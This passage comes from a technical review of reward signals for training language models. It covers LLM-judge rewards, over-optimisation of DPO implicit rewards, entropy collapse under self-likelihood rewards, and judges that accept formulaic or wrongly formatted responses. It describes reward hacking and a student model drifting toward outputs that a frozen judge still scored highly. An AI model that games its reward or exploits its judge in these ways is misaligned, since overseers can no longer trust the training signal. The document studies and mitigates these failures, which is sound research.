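The main experiments, with three runs per method, included a judge that was asked whether an answer was correct, which is closer to a quality score. These are accuracies in per cent on held-out questions. Both judges' rewards are log-probabilities, and the last column uses a program's right-or-wrong check:

| Domain | Before training | "Did you write this?" | "Is this correct?" | Right-or-wrong check |
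|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 57.9 | 70.3 | 71.7 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | 55.7 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Programming | 38.8 | 44.3 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| Database queries | 47.9 | 59.8 | 40.6 | 59.0 |

Apart from the 40.6, which comes from one failed run, training on the judges' rewards works nearly as well as training on checked answers, and sometimes better. One reason may be that the judges' rewards rarely tie. The check gave all four responses the same reward in 74% to 93% of groups, while the authorship reward did so in at most 1.1%. When all four programs in a group were wrong, the authorship reward favored the program that passed more tests in 62% of pairs, so it contained some information about partial success.

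### Over-optimisation of implicit rewards

Training can raise a reward while the quality of the responses falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised against those models, and tracked how the fixed model scored the resulting responses.

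DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL penalty, the best result often came after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The win rates roughly followed

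$$W(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data. This curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, after which further movement does harm. A quadratic curve in $d$ fits about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the hump.

The accuracy of the implicit reward was almost useless for predicting win rates within a given model size. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the hump to how little the preference pairs constrain the model. If there are three possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and two labellers disagree about the first two, the DPO loss is smallest whenever the model gives those two equal probability. They could have 50% each, or 1% each with 98% going to the third response, which nobody has judged.

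These are failures of DPO training, not of reinforcement learning against a frozen implicit reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats the two as different problems because DPO does not use a reward model to score newly explored responses. But they are closely connected, since the derivation of DPO implies that a trained model is already the best model for its own implicit reward at the same $\beta$. Reinforcement learning against that reward, run to completion, would only reproduce the DPO-trained model and its faults, and a weaker KL penalty would exaggerate those faults.

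Stopping early and using a larger $\beta$ both limit how far the model moves from the reference model. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin, was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with the largest model. Correcting for length did not remove the hump and may have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) claims more generally that correcting a single bias redirects the optimisation elsewhere, and extends its analysis to DPO's implicit reward.

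Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the problem to DPO's built-in KL penalty, which works properly only while the model stays close to the reference. New samples from the current model would restore it but are expensive. Instead, they multiply each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)},$$

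with a cap on large values. For the ocean pair, the log-ratios are +1.0 and −0.2, so the weight is $e^{0.8}$, or 2.2. In the earlier case where both responses fell, they are −2.0 and −4.0 and the weight is 0.0025. A pair that the model has largely stopped writing therefore has almost no further effect. Nguyen and colleagues report that this reduces over-optimisation, especially when $\beta$ is small.

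Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, add a penalty that keeps the pair's total probability steady:

$$\lambda\left(\log \frac{\bar\pi(y^+ \mid x)+\bar\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)^2, \qquad \bar\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

The model can still shift probability from the rejected response to the chosen one, but it is penalized for moving probability to responses outside the pair. The penalty is $0.003\lambda$ for the ocean pair and $0.14\lambda$ when the probabilities of both responses fall. The penalty works with both DPO and SimPO. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks.

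### Rewarding a model with its own likelihoods

A different failure arises if the reward for a response is its log-likelihood under the model that is being trained. The average reward is then the negative of the model's entropy, $H(\pi)$, which measures how varied its responses are:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -H(\pi).$$

A model raises this reward by making its responses less varied, whatever their quality. A response that is slightly more likely than the others gets a higher reward, so training makes it even more likely, which raises its reward further.

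A KL penalty opposes this, but only if it is strong. With the penalty, the objective becomes

$$(\beta - 1)\,H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

If $\beta$ is greater than 1, the best model has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/(\beta-1)}$, a sharpened version of the reference model. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, the best model always writes the single response that is most likely under the reference model. For summed log-likelihoods, this response tends to be very short.

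Freezing the scorer at the reference model breaks the feedback loop and gives probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1+1/\beta}$. If three responses start at 50%, 30% and 20%, then with $\beta = 2$ the most likely one ends at 58% with the frozen scorer and 66% with the current model as scorer. With $\beta = 0.1$, that response ends at 99.6% even with the frozen scorer. Freezing helps little unless the penalty is also strong or the reward contains information about quality.

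Dividing by a reference model's likelihood does not solve the problem if the numerator is the current model's likelihood. The average log-ratio is then the KL divergence from the reference, so the reward rises as the model moves away from the reference in any direction, which cancels part or all of the KL penalty.

Experiments broadly support this arithmetic. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report in a review that rewards based on a model's own confidence generally work no better than rewards based on correct answers, and tend to cause reward hacking or a loss of diversity. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who showed that self-rewarding can only sharpen what the model already knows. The likelihood of a fixed reference answer is a safer reward because the scored text comes from the data, not the model.

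### Judges that accept bad responses

A generative judge rewards any wording that makes "Yes" more likely, even if it adds nothing to the answer. Training could in principle lead the model to repeat empty or formulaic responses for every prompt because the judge accepts them.

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* contains milder examples. Adding a heading such as "Candidate response" to an answer raised or lowered the log-probability of the authorship verdict by 0.57 to 0.78 on average, which is roughly a factor of two in probability. Making the answer wrong had a larger effect, and the judge preferred the correct version in at least 91.5% of comparisons. But these edits changed only small parts of otherwise normal answers, and training can produce much stranger ones.

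In the failed run on database queries, the student began to surround its queries with explanations, a format that the checking program rejects, and held-out accuracy fell to zero. Late in training, the judge still gave 69% of the responses in this format a probability above 0.5 of being correct. The average reward did not rise as the format changed, so the student was probably drifting rather than exploiting the judge, but the judge's scores did not stop the drift. A simple format check might have prevented the failure, though the paper did not test one.

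The judge in these experiments was frozen, and a weak KL penalty kept the student near its starting point. Freezing stops the judge from changing with the student but gives the student a fixed target to exploit. The alternative is to keep training the judge on new responses with reliable labels, as PRIME does for implicit rewards in mathematics. This is harder for open-ended answers because no program can supply the labels. An easier precaution is to test saved versions of the student on a separate measure of quality and keep the best one, since the last version was often not the best.

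### The cost of each score

Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, the response 300 and a critique 200. These are the tokens that models of equal size must handle for one response, ignoring the judge's instructions:

| Score | Tokens read in parallel | Tokens generated in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Response likelihood, scalar head or Yes/No verdict | 400 | 0 |
| Implicit reward, two models | 800 | 0 |
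| Verdict or scalar head after one critique | 400 | 200 |
| The same, averaged over 32 critiques | 400 | 6,400 |

The arithmetic required is roughly proportional to the total number of tokens, so one short critique requires less than a second pass with a reference model. The critique usually takes longer, though, because the judge has to generate its 200 tokens one after another. Averaging over 32 critiques requires 17 times as much arithmetic as a single pass.

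An implicit reward needs a pass through the scoring model and a second pass through a reference model. If training already computes a KL penalty against the same reference model, it can reuse the reference likelihoods, so only the scoring pass is extra. Likelihood rewards for reference answers save computation in another way, since the model has to write its reasoning but not an answer.

A judge that does not provide its probabilities must be called more often. With GPT-5 Mini as judge, *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* estimated each probability from ten sampled verdicts, so a training run with 8,000 responses needed 80,000 judge calls instead of 8,000. The judge's size can matter even more than the number of calls, because a 70-billion-parameter model needs about nine times as much arithmetic per pass as an 8-billion-parameter model.
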